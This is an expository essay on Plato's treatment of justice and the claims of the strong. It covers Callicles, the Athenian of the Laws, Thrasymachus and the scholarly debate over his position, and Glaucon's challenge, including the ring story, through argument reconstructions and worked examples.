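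Geometrical equality is equality of ratios. Suppose two people are dividing 40 sacks of grain, and one deserves three times as much as the other. Arithmetical equality gives them 20 sacks each, while geometrical equality gives them 30 and 10, the same ratio as their merits. Callicles thinks that all the possessions of the inferior belong to the superior (484c), so on his view the superior person would get all 40.

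Socrates agrees with Callicles that better people may deserve more. He objects that a proportional division that gives the better man 30 sacks also entitles the other man to his 10, and a man who always wants more than he has will not stop at 30.

As a reply to the argument from nature, Socrates' appeal to the sky is no better supported than Callicles' appeal to animals and invading armies. Both men assume that we should live by the pattern we find in nature, and each picks the part of nature that suits him. Socrates cites unnamed wise men but gives Callicles no reason to copy the sky rather than the animals. He says that reasons of "steel and adamant" hold his conclusions in place, and then that he does not know how these things stand (509a).

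### What safety costs

Callicles had also warned that a philosopher can't protect himself. Socrates replies that people need protection from both suffering wrong and doing it, and that doing it is worse. He then asks how a man can make sure that nobody wrongs him (510a–511a).

To be safe, a man has to rule the city or be a friend of whoever does. If the ruler is a savage and ignorant tyrant, he will fear anyone much better than himself and despise anyone much worse, so his only real friends will be people who share his likes and dislikes. Under such a ruler, a young man who wants to be safe must train himself from an early age to resemble the tyrant. He will end up powerful, and will also do as much wrong as he can get away with.

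Callicles protests that the tyrant's imitator can kill anyone who refuses to imitate him. Socrates replies that he knows this, but that it will be a bad man killing a good one. He doesn't think staying alive is much of an achievement in itself. He gives the example of a ship's pilot who brings whole families safely from Egypt for two drachmas, then walks about on the quay without boasting, because he can't tell which passengers he has benefited by saving them from drowning.

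This will not persuade anyone who doubts that injustice harms the person who commits it, because the comparison depends on that claim. But the point about resemblance holds even if the claim is false, and it applies to a man like Callicles under a tyrant as much as in democratic Athens.

### Strength as a title to rule

Plato worked on the *Laws* until late in life, and according to one ancient report he left it unfinished. In it, an unnamed Athenian visitor, the Cretan Clinias and the Spartan Megillus discuss laws as they walk to a temple of Zeus in Crete, and then plan a new colony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Laws* (2026) treats the Athenian as Plato's spokesman. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* is more cautious, and mentions that Aristotle took the Athenian to be Socrates.

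In the third book of Plato's *Laws*, in R. G. Bury's translation of 1926, the Athenian lists seven accepted claims to rule (690a–c):

- parents over children
- the noble over the ignoble
- older people over younger
- masters over slaves
- the stronger over the weaker
- the wise over the ignorant
- whoever wins when people draw lots

He says that the rule of the stronger is very common among living creatures and is "according to nature", as Pindar said. However, Pindar does not mention nature in the lines that Sententiae Antiquae's *Custom, Violence, and Law* (2022) translates. He then tells Pindar that the wise have the most important claim to rule, and that this claim is not against nature either. By this he means the natural rule of law over willing subjects, without force.

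This is a more generous treatment than Callicles got. The Athenian accepts that strength is one basis on which people claim to rule, and that rule by the stronger is in some sense natural. He objects that it is only one of seven claims, and that they conflict and so are a source of civil war. Even here, being natural is not enough to settle who should rule. Plato is less generous in Book IV, where the Athenian, in Benjamin Jowett's translation of the *Laws*, counts the principle of might among the "false principles of government".

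The Athenian also thinks that very great power is bad for whoever has it. He compares it to too much sail, which capsizes a ship, and too much food, which makes a body ill. He says no young human soul can hold the highest power and answer to nobody without filling with folly, earning the hatred of its closest friends and losing the power (691c–d). Sparta survived because it had two kings instead of one, and gave a council of 28 elders and a board of magistrates power to restrain them.

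His other evidence is the Persian royal family. Cyrus built the empire but left women and eunuchs to bring up his sons, and they let nobody oppose the boys in anything. Cambyses killed his brother, went mad with drink and lost the throne. Darius, who was not a king's son, won it back and made laws that introduced some equality. Then he brought up Xerxes in luxury, and Xerxes suffered much the same fate as Cambyses.

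Callicles used Darius and Xerxes as examples of natural justice and said that nothing could be worse for a king's son than self-control. The *Laws* uses Persian kings to argue that kings' sons do need self-control and that unlimited power ruins any human soul. But a few Persian kings are weak evidence for a claim about every human soul. The argument also addresses only whether unlimited power benefits the ruler, and a tyrant could ruin himself and still have had the right to rule.

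### Soul before body

Book X of Plato's *Laws* deals with the view that there is no justice in nature, and with the physics behind it. The Athenian describes people who hold that fire, water, earth and air exist by nature and chance, and that these came together without any mind to guide them and produced the stars, the seasons, animals and plants (889a–890a). Human skill, in their view, came much later. A few skills, such as medicine and farming, work together with nature and produce something serious, but lawmaking is entirely artificial. They say the gods exist only by convention, which is why they differ from place to place, and that nothing is just by nature, since people are always arguing about justice and changing it.

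The Athenian says that young people who hear this conclude that "the height of justice is to succeed by force" and that the naturally right life is to be master of others instead of their slave under the law. He doesn't name anyone. In his notes, Bury suggests that the physics comes from the atomists Leucippus and Democritus and the view of the gods from Critias, but the conclusion about force sounds most like Callicles.

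The Athenian thinks the mistake is to put matter first. If soul is older than body, then thought, skill and law, which belong to soul, are older than hardness and weight, and have a better claim to the name of nature. He admits that this holds only if he can prove that soul is older (892c). His proof, in the pages that follow (893b–896c), goes like this:

1. Some things that move others are themselves moved by something else. Others move themselves.
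2. In a chain of things that move one another, nothing that gets its motion from something else can be the first cause.
3. If everything stood still, only something that moves itself could start things moving again.
4. So the first motion was self-motion.
5. Whatever moves itself is alive, and "soul" is just the name for motion that can move itself.
6. So soul came before body and governs it.

This argument is far more serious than the appeal to wise men in the *Gorgias*, but it has gaps. The chain of movers may have no beginning, in which case there is no first cause. And if there was a first motion, it need not have been a living one. Radium atoms, which nobody thinks have souls, break up without anything pushing them.

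A more awkward problem for defenders of justice is the Athenian's claim that if soul causes everything, it causes bad things as well as good, and unjust things as well as just (896d). Greed belongs to soul too, so if law is natural because it comes from soul, the wish to break the law is natural for the same reason.

The Athenian therefore has to show that the soul in charge of the universe is good. He says there must be at least two souls, one that does good and one capable of the opposite. Reason resembles the motion of a globe spinning evenly in one place, and unreason resembles disordered motion. The heavens turn regularly, so the best soul must be driving them. Clinias says it would be impious to think anything else. The Athenian then argues that the gods care about human beings, as good craftsmen care about small details, and that nobody can bribe them to overlook injustice.

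Plato brings back something like Hesiod's Zeus and supports him with an argument from physics. He also replaces the gods of the Melian dialogue, who rule wherever they have the power, with gods who rule because they are good.

The colony uses punishment as well as argument. People who are honestly mistaken about the gods spend at least five years in prison, where members of a senior council visit and instruct them. A second conviction carries the death penalty. The Athenian had praised the rule of law over willing subjects, without force, but he prescribes force for the unwilling.

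### What a reader has to believe

To accept the whole reply, a reader has to believe that:

- motion had a first source
- only a soul can move itself
- the soul that governs the heavens is good, and its goodness includes justice
- human beings should live by the order that this soul maintains

Regular motion is poor evidence for a good soul. Physicists explain the paths of the planets by gravity, and a perfectly regular machine can do great harm. If the reader must assume that a good soul is a just one, the reply takes for granted what Callicles denies. Even someone who accepts a good soul in the heavens needs a reason to think that a particular law, such as one requiring equal shares, expresses what that soul wants.

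Plato may not have needed to attack the physics. He thinks it leads young people to worship force, but it doesn't do so by itself. The anonymous writer who defended law had already argued that people need it to live together, and that argument doesn't depend on what the stars are made of. The people in Book X also contradict themselves when they conclude that it is just by nature for the strong to win, since their premises imply that nothing is just by nature.

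## Thrasymachus: justice as the advantage of the stronger

Thrasymachus bases his attack on justice only on what he thinks anyone can see going on in Greek cities, without any theory about nature or the gods. In the first book of Plato's *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), he is a guest at Polemarchus' house in Piraeus, the port of Athens. Socrates has just persuaded Polemarchus that it is never just to harm anyone. Thrasymachus, who has been trying to interrupt, hurls himself at them like a wild beast (336b). He tells Socrates to stop asking questions and say what justice is, and forbids him to answer that it is the beneficial, the profitable or the advantageous. Socrates says he does not know. Thrasymachus says he has a better answer but wants a fee for it, and Socrates' friends promise to pay.

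### Three descriptions of justice

Thrasymachus says that "the just is nothing else than the advantage of the stronger" (338c). Socrates pretends to take this literally. He asks whether, since beef is good for Polydamas, a champion fighter stronger than anyone in the room, it is also good and just for the rest of them. Thrasymachus calls him a buffoon and explains that he means political strength. Some cities have a tyrant, some a democracy and some an aristocracy, and in each the ruling party is the strong one. It makes laws for its own advantage, tells its subjects that obeying these laws is just, and punishes anyone who breaks them. He concludes that justice is the same everywhere, "the advantage of the established government" (339a).

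Suppose the poor rule a city and tax large estates to pay themselves for jury service. A rich man who pays the tax does what the city calls just, and the poor benefit. If the rich then seize power, abolish the tax and let only landowners hold office, a poor man who respects the new law also does what the city calls just, and the rich benefit. The two laws have little in common except that each serves the people who made it.

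After losing an argument about doctors and pilots, Thrasymachus gives a long speech in which he calls justice "the other fellow's good" (343c). He says that an honest man who goes into business with a dishonest one always comes away with less. The honest man also pays more tax on the same property. If he holds office, his own affairs suffer, he takes nothing from public funds, and he annoys his friends by refusing to do them unjust favours. Thrasymachus's clearest example of the benefits of injustice is the tyrant, who takes everybody's property all at once. People call a man who robs a single temple or house a thief, but they call a man who enslaves a whole city happy and blessed.

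Thrasymachus treats these three statements as a single view, and they agree for an ordinary subject. When a farmer pays the tyrant's tax, the money goes to the tyrant, who is at once the stronger man, the government and someone other than the farmer. But when the tyrant robs a temple, he benefits only himself. The robbery is then just if justice is the advantage of the stronger, but unjust if justice is the advantage of another person. Thrasymachus plainly thinks it is unjust, since he calls tyranny "the most consummate form of injustice" (344a).

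Business partnerships pose a different problem. When the honest man divides the profits fairly, he benefits someone else, but his partner may be no stronger than he is and have nothing to do with the government.

| What someone does | Benefits the stronger? | Benefits the government? | Benefits another person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A farmer pays the tyrant's tax | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The tyrant robs a temple | Yes | Yes | No |
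| A man divides profits fairly with an equal | No | No | Yes |

### Attempts to reconcile them

According to the survey in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus*, many scholars pick one of Thrasymachus' statements and play down the others. George Grote and G. F. Hourani took him for a conventionalist, someone who thinks that justice is obedience to the local laws, whatever they are. He does agree that subjects must do whatever their rulers enact, and that this is justice (339c). But conventionalism by itself is not cynical. As Rachel Barney points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Socrates argues in Xenophon's *Memorabilia* that the lawful and the just are the same. Conventionalism also gives the wrong result about the tyrant, who could legalize his robberies and so make them just.

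G. B. Kerferd and P. P. Nicholson thought that Thrasymachus' main point was that justice is another person's good. On their reading, he is an egoist who thinks that justice conflicts with a person's own interest. This fits his examples of the tyrant and the business partners. But it does not explain why he cares so much about governments, or why he ends his speech by repeating that the just is the advantage of the stronger, "as I said in the beginning" (344c).

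Wedgwood (2017), in *The Coherence of Thrasymachus*, finds a "hideously coherent logic" in Thrasymachus' beliefs. Barney refers to Wedgwood for one way to make them consistent, which is to take "the stronger" to mean whoever is stronger than the person acting. Nobody is stronger than the tyrant, so the formula applies only to his subjects, and his robbery no longer counts as just. Nawar (2018), in *Thrasymachus' Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic 1*, notes that a definition of this kind applies at every level of society. A cobbler's slave acts justly when he benefits the cobbler, the cobbler when he benefits his landlord, and the landlord when he benefits the city's rulers.

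The definition also implies that rulers cannot act justly. Thrasymachus mentions just men who hold office, but they could be officials under someone stronger. Business partners are harder to reconcile with the definition if neither is stronger than the other.

Everson (2020), in *Thrasymachus on Justice, Rulers, and Laws in Republic I*, thinks that nobody can reconcile the statements and that Plato did not mean anyone to. Thrasymachus first makes justice depend on which laws the rulers have passed. When he later describes it as another person's good, he has dropped this view without saying so, because obeying the law is now only one way a just man puts other people first. Everson thinks Plato is portraying a careless thinker who finds several positions attractive and conflates them.

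All these readings assume that Thrasymachus is trying to define justice. Barney, who cites similar work by Anderson, thinks he is debunking it. On this reading, he takes for granted that justice means keeping the law and not taking more than one's share. He wants to show that it benefits other people and leaves the just person worse off, and that rulers use talk of justice to control their subjects. When he says that justice is "nothing else than" the advantage of the stronger, he is speaking like a disappointed voter who says that elections are nothing but theatre. This removes the conflict, because the tyrant can then be unjust in the ordinary sense.

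This seems the best reading, though it has a weakness. Thrasymachus says that anyone who reasons correctly will find that justice is the same everywhere, which sounds like a definition. In his notes to Plato's *Republic* (1930), Shorey remarks that Thrasymachus, unlike several others whom Socrates questions, understands what a definition is. Thrasymachus also defends his formula against Socrates as though it had to be true without exception.

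Barney adds that the debunking rests on two assumptions Thrasymachus never argues for. One is that wealth, power and the pleasures they bring are what make a life go well. The other is that these goods are zero-sum, so one person can have more only if somebody else has less. Without the second assumption, a just act might benefit both the person who does it and everyone else.

### A tyrant who is not in the right

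Thrasymachus never contrasts nature with convention or says that nature gives the strong a right to anything. He admires the successful tyrant but calls him completely unjust, whereas Callicles would call him just by nature. This counts against the reading of Eduard Zeller, Ulrich von Wilamowitz and Leo Strauss, who thought that Thrasymachus, like Callicles, believed in a natural right of the strong to rule the weak.

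Thrasymachus thinks subjects who obey out of justice are foolish. He does not argue, as Everson points out someone might, that strength deserves obedience and that laws made by the strong are therefore just. That would be a principle of justice that held before anyone made a law. Some people in Book IV of Plato's *Laws* use the same slogan as Thrasymachus and seem to hold this view, since the Athenian connects them with Pindar and the decree of nature.

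He comes closest to it when Socrates asks whether he considers justice a vice (348c). He calls justice simplicity instead, and injustice good judgement, but then agrees to class injustice with virtue and wisdom. Socrates says this is harder to answer than the view that injustice is profitable but shameful, roughly Polus's position in the *Gorgias*. Even so, someone can think injustice clever and admirable without thinking it just. Barney describes Thrasymachus as stuck halfway, because he no longer respects the ordinary language of justice but has found nothing convincing to replace it.

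"Might makes right" therefore describes Thrasymachus's view only in a limited sense. He thinks power determines what people in a city call just, but gives them no reason to obey except to avoid punishment.

### When rulers make mistakes

Socrates begins his attack by finding an inconsistency in what Thrasymachus has said (339b–e):

1. It is just to do what benefits the rulers, and not just to do what harms them.
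2. It is just to obey the rulers.
3. Rulers sometimes make mistakes and order things that harm them.
4. So obeying such an order is both just and not just.

Thrasymachus claims both that it is just to obey rulers and that justice is what benefits them. These claims conflict if a tyrant bans grain imports to punish some merchants and the hungry city then throws him out. His subjects acted justly by the first claim, because they obeyed the ban, but not by the second, because their obedience helped to bring him down.

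Thrasymachus has accepted all three premises. Clitophon, another guest, tries to defend him by suggesting that he meant whatever the stronger *believes* is to his advantage (340b). Obeying the ban would then be just, since the tyrant thought it would help him, and the contradiction would disappear.

Some scholars think that Thrasymachus should have accepted this offer, but he rejects it at once. If he accepted it, he would have to allow that just behaviour might do the rulers no good at all, and he wants to say that it makes them happy. He would have done better to weaken his claim and say that rulers usually know what is good for them. An occasional mistake doesn't show that they make laws for anyone else's benefit.

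Thrasymachus denies that rulers make mistakes (340d–341a). Strictly speaking, he says, a doctor who gets a treatment wrong is not a doctor with respect to that mistake, and a man who gets a sum wrong is not a calculator. A craftsman makes a mistake when he lacks the knowledge his craft requires, and at that moment he is not a craftsman. In the same way, a ruler in the strict sense never makes mistakes and always decrees what is best for himself.

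Julia Annas objects that Thrasymachus's claim that true experts never err flouts what we believe about doctors and rulers. Nawar shows that the claim was less eccentric in Greece, where other writers also thought of a craft (*technē*), a skilled practice with its own aim and standards, as complete knowledge that leaves nothing to luck. In Plato's *Euthydemus*, Socrates says that wisdom never makes a mistake, because otherwise it would not be wisdom. According to Nawar, such remarks assume that anyone who has the skill to do something at a certain time, and tries to do it then, succeeds. By this severe standard, an archer who drops her arrow because a spectator knocks her arm does not have the skill of archery at that moment.

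Even if the idea was respectable, it weakens Thrasymachus' case. He had started from the people who actually hold power in Greek cities, and those people do make mistakes. Everson argues that Thrasymachus has changed the subject from whoever has the power to make laws to rulers who make them skilfully. C. D. C. Reeve instead thinks that Thrasymachus had the strict sense in mind all along but spoke loosely at first. Everson replies that Thrasymachus would then have immediately denied that rulers make mistakes, but he agreed without hesitation that they do.

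The strict sense of "ruler" also makes it hard for subjects to find out what is just. The tyrant who banned grain imports was not a ruler in this sense when he did so, but nobody could have known that until the city went hungry.

### Doctors, pilots and shepherds

Annas calls the rest of Socrates' arguments "weak and unconvincing to an amazing degree". Nawar rates them more highly because they draw on Thrasymachus' own claims about crafts. Both could be right, since an argument may succeed against Thrasymachus, given what he has said, without giving anyone else a reason to accept its conclusion.

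Socrates asks first whether a doctor in the strict sense is a moneymaker or a healer, and Thrasymachus says a healer. Many readers think that Socrates then generalises from medicine and a few other crafts. Nawar finds a more abstract argument (341d–342c):

1. Every craft provides something advantageous, either for itself or for its object, the thing it works on.
2. Every craft is perfect.
3. A perfect craft does not provide anything for itself, because it needs nothing.
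4. So every craft provides something advantageous for its object.

Socrates argues that medicine, if it never errs, needs nothing itself, unlike the body, which needs medicine because it falls ill. He adds that crafts rule over the things they work on. He concludes that a ruler in the strict sense looks to the advantage of his subjects, who are weaker than he is.

Thrasymachus asks whether Socrates has a nurse, because she has let him go about with a runny nose and hasn't taught him to tell the shepherd from the sheep (343a). He says that shepherds fatten their sheep for their masters' benefit and their own, and that rulers think about their subjects in the same way.

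This is a good reply. The craft of herding may need nothing, but the shepherd needs food. A craft can also benefit someone who is neither the craftsman nor its object. As Nawar mentions, shepherds in the ancient world often looked after other people's flocks for pay, so the owner gained when the sheep grew fat.

Socrates answers that a shepherd in the strict sense thinks only of what is best for the sheep, and that if he thinks about eating them, he does so as a diner and not as a shepherd (345c–d). Raising sheep and eating them are different activities, but the owner still wants the sheep healthy so that he can eat or sell them. Likewise, a tyrant can keep his subjects well fed and peaceful so that they pay more tax. And some crafts do not benefit their objects at all, such as a fisherman's skill at catching fish or a general's at defeating enemies.

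The argument therefore fails to show that ruling serves the ruled. It does show that Thrasymachus cannot infer that rulers are selfish from their expertise alone, since someone may know exactly how to run a city and still have to decide for whose benefit to run it.

### Pay for ruling

Socrates next asks whether rulers hold office willingly, and Thrasymachus says he knows very well that they do (345e). Socrates replies that people demand pay for it, which suggests that the benefit of ruling goes to others. He argues that each craft has its own product, as medicine produces health and piloting produces safety at sea. A pilot's health may improve on a voyage, but this does not turn piloting into medicine. Similarly, a doctor's fee comes from the separate craft of earning wages, which he practises alongside medicine (346a–d).

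Socrates adds that the best people want neither money nor honour for ruling, so they must face a penalty for refusing. The greatest penalty is being ruled by someone worse. In a city of good men, people would compete to avoid office as they now compete to hold it (347d).

John Beversluis thinks this argument establishes nothing, and calls it perhaps the weakest in Plato's early dialogues. One difficulty is that wage-earning benefits the person who practises it, although Socrates maintains that no craft benefits its practitioner. Nawar replies that this is a problem for Thrasymachus, whose own strict way of talking commits him to saying that wage-earning is a craft. Thrasymachus also cannot infer that herding aims at wages merely because shepherds receive them.

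Socrates can fairly distinguish the craft of ruling from the craft of enriching oneself, but the distinction does not help a tyrant's subjects if he practises both at once. The demand for pay does not prove much either, because people may want pay for tedious offices, but men have fought civil wars to become tyrants.

### Tuning a lyre

Socrates now puts off the question of whether justice is the advantage of the stronger. He thinks it matters far more whether the unjust live better than the just, as Thrasymachus has said they do (347e). His first argument on this subject uses the verb *pleonektein*, which is related to *pleonexia* and which translators often render as "outdo" (349b–350c):

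1. A just man tries to outdo unjust men but not other just men. An unjust man tries to outdo everybody.
2. A musician tuning a lyre tries to outdo unmusical people but not other musicians. An unmusical person tries to outdo everybody.
3. So the just man is like the expert, and the unjust man is like the ignorant person.
4. People have the qualities of those they are like.
5. So the just man is wise and good, and the unjust man is ignorant and bad.

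Thrasymachus resists and sweats a great deal, since it is summer, and Socrates sees him blush for the first time.

Thrasymachus should have resisted Socrates' argument harder. A surgeon and a pickpocket both have steady hands, but this similarity doesn't qualify the pickpocket to operate. The argument also uses "outdo" in two senses, since the unmusical person tries to do better than musicians, while the unjust man tries to take more than others have.

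Readers often object that experts do compete with one another. Nawar points out that Thrasymachus can't easily say this, because he thinks a real expert never errs, and nobody can improve on a perfect performance. He can still reply by separating the two senses of "outdo". A perfect ruler could not rule better than another perfect ruler, but he might still want the other's territory.

*Philosophy at the Gymnasium*, an introduction to Greek ethics, also objects that Socrates gives no reason to think that justice has a correct measure, as tuning does. A string has a correct pitch, between sharp and flat, so it makes no sense to try to tune it better than someone who has already got it right.

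Barney nevertheless finds an important point in the argument, that the goods crafts produce are not zero-sum. A musician who plays in tune doesn't put another out of tune, and a doctor who cures one patient doesn't make anyone else ill. If the best things in life were all like this, the unjust man would be wrong about what to want. But only one person can have sole power over a city, and nobody else can have what a tyrant takes from a temple. Socrates has not yet shown that such things matter less than health or music.

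### A gang of thieves

Socrates then asks whether a city, an army or a band of robbers could achieve anything together if its members wronged one another (351c). Thrasymachus agrees that they could not. Socrates says that injustice causes hatred and quarrels, so men who carry out a crime together must have some justice among them. Otherwise they would have attacked one another as well as their victims. He says such men are only "half corrupted by injustice", and concludes that completely unjust people cannot get anything done (352c).

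This is the most convincing of his arguments. Suppose ten robbers steal 100 drachmas every night and share the money equally. If one of them secretly keeps 50 one night, he gets 40 more than his share. But if the others find out and the gang breaks up, he loses 10 drachmas a night from then on, and after four nights he has lost everything he gained by cheating. A tyrant is in much the same position, since he depends on guards and tax collectors who can leave him or turn on him.

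But the argument shows only that the strong need justice within their own group. Travellers gain nothing when the robbers share the money fairly, and they probably lose by it, because a gang that works well together can rob more people. Socrates had introduced the subject by asking whether a city that enslaves other cities can do so without justice (351b), but he shows only that it needs justice among its own citizens. The Athenians could hardly have besieged Melos for months if their generals had cheated the soldiers and the soldiers had robbed one another, but treating each other fairly would not have helped the Melians.

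Thrasymachus could therefore accept the argument and advise the unjust man to treat his accomplices fairly for as long as he needs them. He could also deny that justice keeps the gang together. Each robber may leave the money alone only because he expects to make more that way, and he may be willing to rob his friends as soon as that becomes more profitable.

Socrates then says that injustice does the same thing to a single person, making him unable to act and an enemy to himself (352a). As Nawar reconstructs it, this step requires the premise that something is unjust if and only if its parts wrong one another. The gang is a counterexample, because its members treat one another fairly and it is still unjust to travellers. Similarly, a man might be at peace with himself and cheat everyone he meets.

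Socrates could answer that neither the gang nor this man is completely unjust. But when Thrasymachus called the tyrant's injustice complete, he meant that the tyrant wrongs a whole city at once. He never suggested that the tyrant also wrongs his own guards, let alone himself.

Socrates adds that the gods are also just, so they will hate the unjust man. Thrasymachus doesn't contest this, saying he doesn't want to offend the company. The historical Thrasymachus complained that the gods overlook justice, so he might have objected more strongly.

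### The work of the soul

The last argument is about what souls are for (352d–354a):

1. A thing's function is what only it can do, or what it does better than anything else.
2. A thing performs its function well only if it has the virtue that belongs to it.
3. The functions of the soul are managing, ruling, deliberating and living.
4. The virtue of the soul is justice.
5. So a just soul lives well, and an unjust soul lives badly.
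6. Whoever lives well is happy.

Socrates explains functions with everyday examples. Only eyes can see, and while a dagger can cut vine branches, a pruning knife does it best.

The argument depends on the premise that justice is the virtue of the soul. Socrates says they have already agreed on this, but his main support for it was the faulty comparison with musicians. Someone who doubts the premise can point out that burglary takes planning and management, and some burglars are very good at both. "Living well" is also ambiguous, much like "doing well" in the *Gorgias*, because a person may live rightly without having a pleasant or successful life. Thrasymachus says only that the conclusion follows by Socrates' reasoning.

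Socrates isn't satisfied either. He compares himself to a glutton who snatches at each new dish before properly enjoying the last one. He says he never found out what justice is, so he can hardly know whether it is a virtue or whether it makes people happy (354b–c). In the next book, Glaucon restates Thrasymachus' case and asks for a better answer.

### Rulers and the word "just"

None of these arguments refutes what Thrasymachus said about actual cities, that their governments make laws for their own advantage and then call it just to obey them. At most, Socrates has shown that a ruler in the strict sense would behave differently, and Greek cities did not have such rulers. Barney thinks Plato's own political views seem to support the charge. In his notes to the *Republic*, Shorey finds the same idea in the Old Oligarch, an anonymous critic of Athenian democracy, and mentions that Plato and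 Aristotle both protested against treating the rule of one class as justice. They probably protested because this was happening.

If rulers make laws for their own advantage, as Thrasymachus claims, the laws should change when power changes hands. Some did when oligarchs took over Athens in 411 BCE. They abolished pay for most public offices, and that pay had made it possible for poor men to serve. Laws against theft fit his claim less well, since democracies and oligarchies both had them. These laws benefit rulers, who own things that others might steal, but they also benefit nearly everyone else. Thrasymachus has good evidence that rulers can and often do bend the law in their own favour, but not that every law benefits them at their subjects' expense.

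His charge also relies on the ordinary idea of justice he mocks. Calling their laws just benefits rulers only because it deceives their subjects, who think the word means more than "good for the rulers". A citizen who discovers that the rulers wrote a law purely for their own benefit has a reason to doubt that it is just.

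## Glaucon's challenge and the answer of the Republic

At the start of Book II of Plato's *Republic*, Plato's brother Glaucon says that Thrasymachus gave in too soon, like a snake that Socrates had charmed. Glaucon says he believes that justice is better than injustice, but he has heard Thrasymachus and countless others argue the opposite at length, and has never heard anyone answer them properly. He therefore offers to make the best case for injustice he can, and asks Socrates to reply.

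Glaucon first sorts good things into three kinds (357b–d):

- things we want for their own sake, such as joy and harmless pleasures
- things we want both for their own sake and for what comes from them, such as understanding, sight and health
- things that are unpleasant in themselves and that we want only for what comes from them, such as exercise, medical treatment and earning money

Socrates puts justice with health. Glaucon says most people put it with medical treatment.

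### A bargain among people who cannot do better

Glaucon begins with where people say justice came from (358e–359b):

1. By nature it is good to wrong others and bad to be wronged.
2. The harm of being wronged is greater than the benefit of wronging others.
3. So people who cannot wrong others without being wronged themselves do better to agree that nobody will do either.
4. They make laws, and call whatever the laws command just.
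5. Justice is therefore a compromise between the best thing, which is to do wrong and get away with it, and the worst, which is to suffer wrong and be unable to take revenge.

Suppose that robbing a neighbour is worth 5 to a farmer and that being robbed costs him 8. His results are then:

| | His neighbour robs him | His neighbour leaves him alone |
|---|---|---|
| He robs his neighbour | −3 | 5 |
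| He leaves his neighbour alone | −8 | 0 |

If both men steal, each ends up with −3, so both gain by agreeing to stop. But a man who can rob others and is too strong to be robbed already has 5, and the agreement would reduce this to 0. Glaucon says anyone who really had this power would never make such an agreement, "for he would be mad".

In his notes to the *Republic*, Shorey says that Glaucon's principle is the same as Callicles'. On both accounts, a strong man has no reason to accept ordinary justice. But for Callicles the weak make laws to hold down their betters, while for Glaucon people make them for protection from one another. Glaucon's account is a much milder attack on justice, because the laws do benefit the people who agree to them.

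It is less clear whether the strong man who stays out of the agreement does anything unjust. If justice exists only because people agreed to it, his robberies may be neither just nor unjust, since he agreed to nothing. Some readers find a similar view in what the envoys said at Melos. But Glaucon also says that people did each other injustice *before* they made any agreement, so he seems to think the word "injustice" already applied. Either way, Glaucon never says that the strong man has a right to what he takes.

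### The shepherd's ring

The table also shows that a farmer who has made the agreement would still gain by secretly breaking it, since 5 is better than 0. Glaucon illustrates this with a story (359c–360b). A shepherd in Lydia goes down into a chasm opened by an earthquake and takes a gold ring from a corpse inside a hollow bronze horse. Later, when he turns the ring inwards while sitting with the other shepherds, they talk about him as if he had left. Once he is sure that the ring makes him invisible, he arranges to go to the palace as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

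Glaucon then imagines two such rings, one for a just man and one for an unjust man. He says nobody would be strong-willed enough to keep his hands off other people's property when he could take what he liked from the market, sleep with anyone and kill anyone, so both men would act the same way. He concludes that people are just only because they have to be. If somebody had the ring and did no wrong, others would praise him in front of one another, for fear of being wronged themselves, but privately think him a fool.

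People usually call this story the ring of Gyges, after a famous Lydian king, but in Plato's text the ring belongs to an unnamed ancestor of Gyges. Anderson thinks Plato left him nameless because he could be anybody. Nothing suggests that he is braver or cleverer than the other shepherds, as one of Callicles' lions would be, and he becomes king because he happened to find a ring. Glaucon says that every creature by nature pursues its own advantage, and that only law forces it to respect equality. On this view, people differ in whether they can get away with injustice, not in whether they are naturally strong or weak, and a man's position can change quickly. Antiphon's unseen lawbreaker was also an ordinary man, but without a ring he had to wait until nobody was looking.

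Case, in *Why be Moral?*, doubts that everyone who had the ring would behave like the shepherd. Most people would probably do some wrong with it, but most also care about others to some degree, and a few might use it to do good. This seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that nobody is willingly just.

Even if everyone would misuse the ring, that would not prove that misusing it is good for them. Most people overeat at a free banquet, but doing so does not make them healthier. Glaucon needs a separate argument that the unjust life is better.

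### The unjust man with a good name

Glaucon compares two extreme cases (360e–362c). The unjust man is as skilled as a good pilot or doctor. He knows what he can manage and attempts nothing else, and if he slips he can talk or fight his way out of it. Because everyone thinks he is just, he holds office, marries into any family he likes, profits from every partnership, helps his friends, harms his enemies and pays for magnificent sacrifices to the gods. The just man does no wrong, but everyone thinks he is unjust until he dies. He is whipped and racked, his eyes are burned out, and he is finally crucified.

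Earlier defenders of justice had relied heavily on the argument that it brings a good reputation. The sophist Prodicus told a story in which Virtue promises the young Heracles that people will honour him and sing about him forever. The anonymous writer who defended law also appealed to the value of a good name. Anderson finds no text before the Republic that considers an unjust man with an outstanding reputation for justice, and calls this figure the "Dorian Rogue" after Oscar Wilde's Dorian Gray. If such a man can exist, a good name is no longer a reason to be just, because he can have one and still keep the money he stole.

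Anderson points out that Glaucon and his brother Adeimantus think such a man could exist, since they mention the money, friends, political clubs and teachers of speaking he would need. The anonymous writer would have replied that people are too suspicious to be fooled for long. Plato partly agrees. In Book X Socrates says that he accepted the case only for the sake of argument, and that people usually find out in the end who is just (612c–613e). By then he thinks he has shown that justice is better even if nobody finds out.

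Glaucon's comparison is a severe test because it changes two things at once, giving one man justice and the other the reputation for it. If a good name is worth 10 and the profits of injustice 5, the unjust man starts 15 ahead, even before anyone tortures the just man. Justice could be worth 12 in itself and still lose. Case makes a similar point, that our reasons to be just might be real and still give way to stronger ones. But the test is fair to Socrates, since he wants to show that justice is better whatever happens.

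### What justice does on its own

Adeimantus adds that even people who recommend justice praise only its rewards. Fathers tell their sons that a good name leads to high office and a good marriage. Hesiod promises the just prosperity, and other poets promise them an endless drinking party in Hades. Adeimantus wants Socrates to leave out these rewards and explain what justice does to the soul of the person who has it, whether or not gods and men notice. If people had heard that from childhood, he says, each would guard against his own injustice instead of his neighbours' (367a).

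Scholars disagree about which effects of justice Socrates has to leave out. Most think Glaucon is drawing the modern distinction between intrinsic value, which a thing has apart from its effects, and instrumental value, which it has because of them. Socrates would then have to ignore every effect of justice, even peace of mind. Terence Irwin concludes that Plato must show that justice is the main *part* of happiness, not a cause of it.

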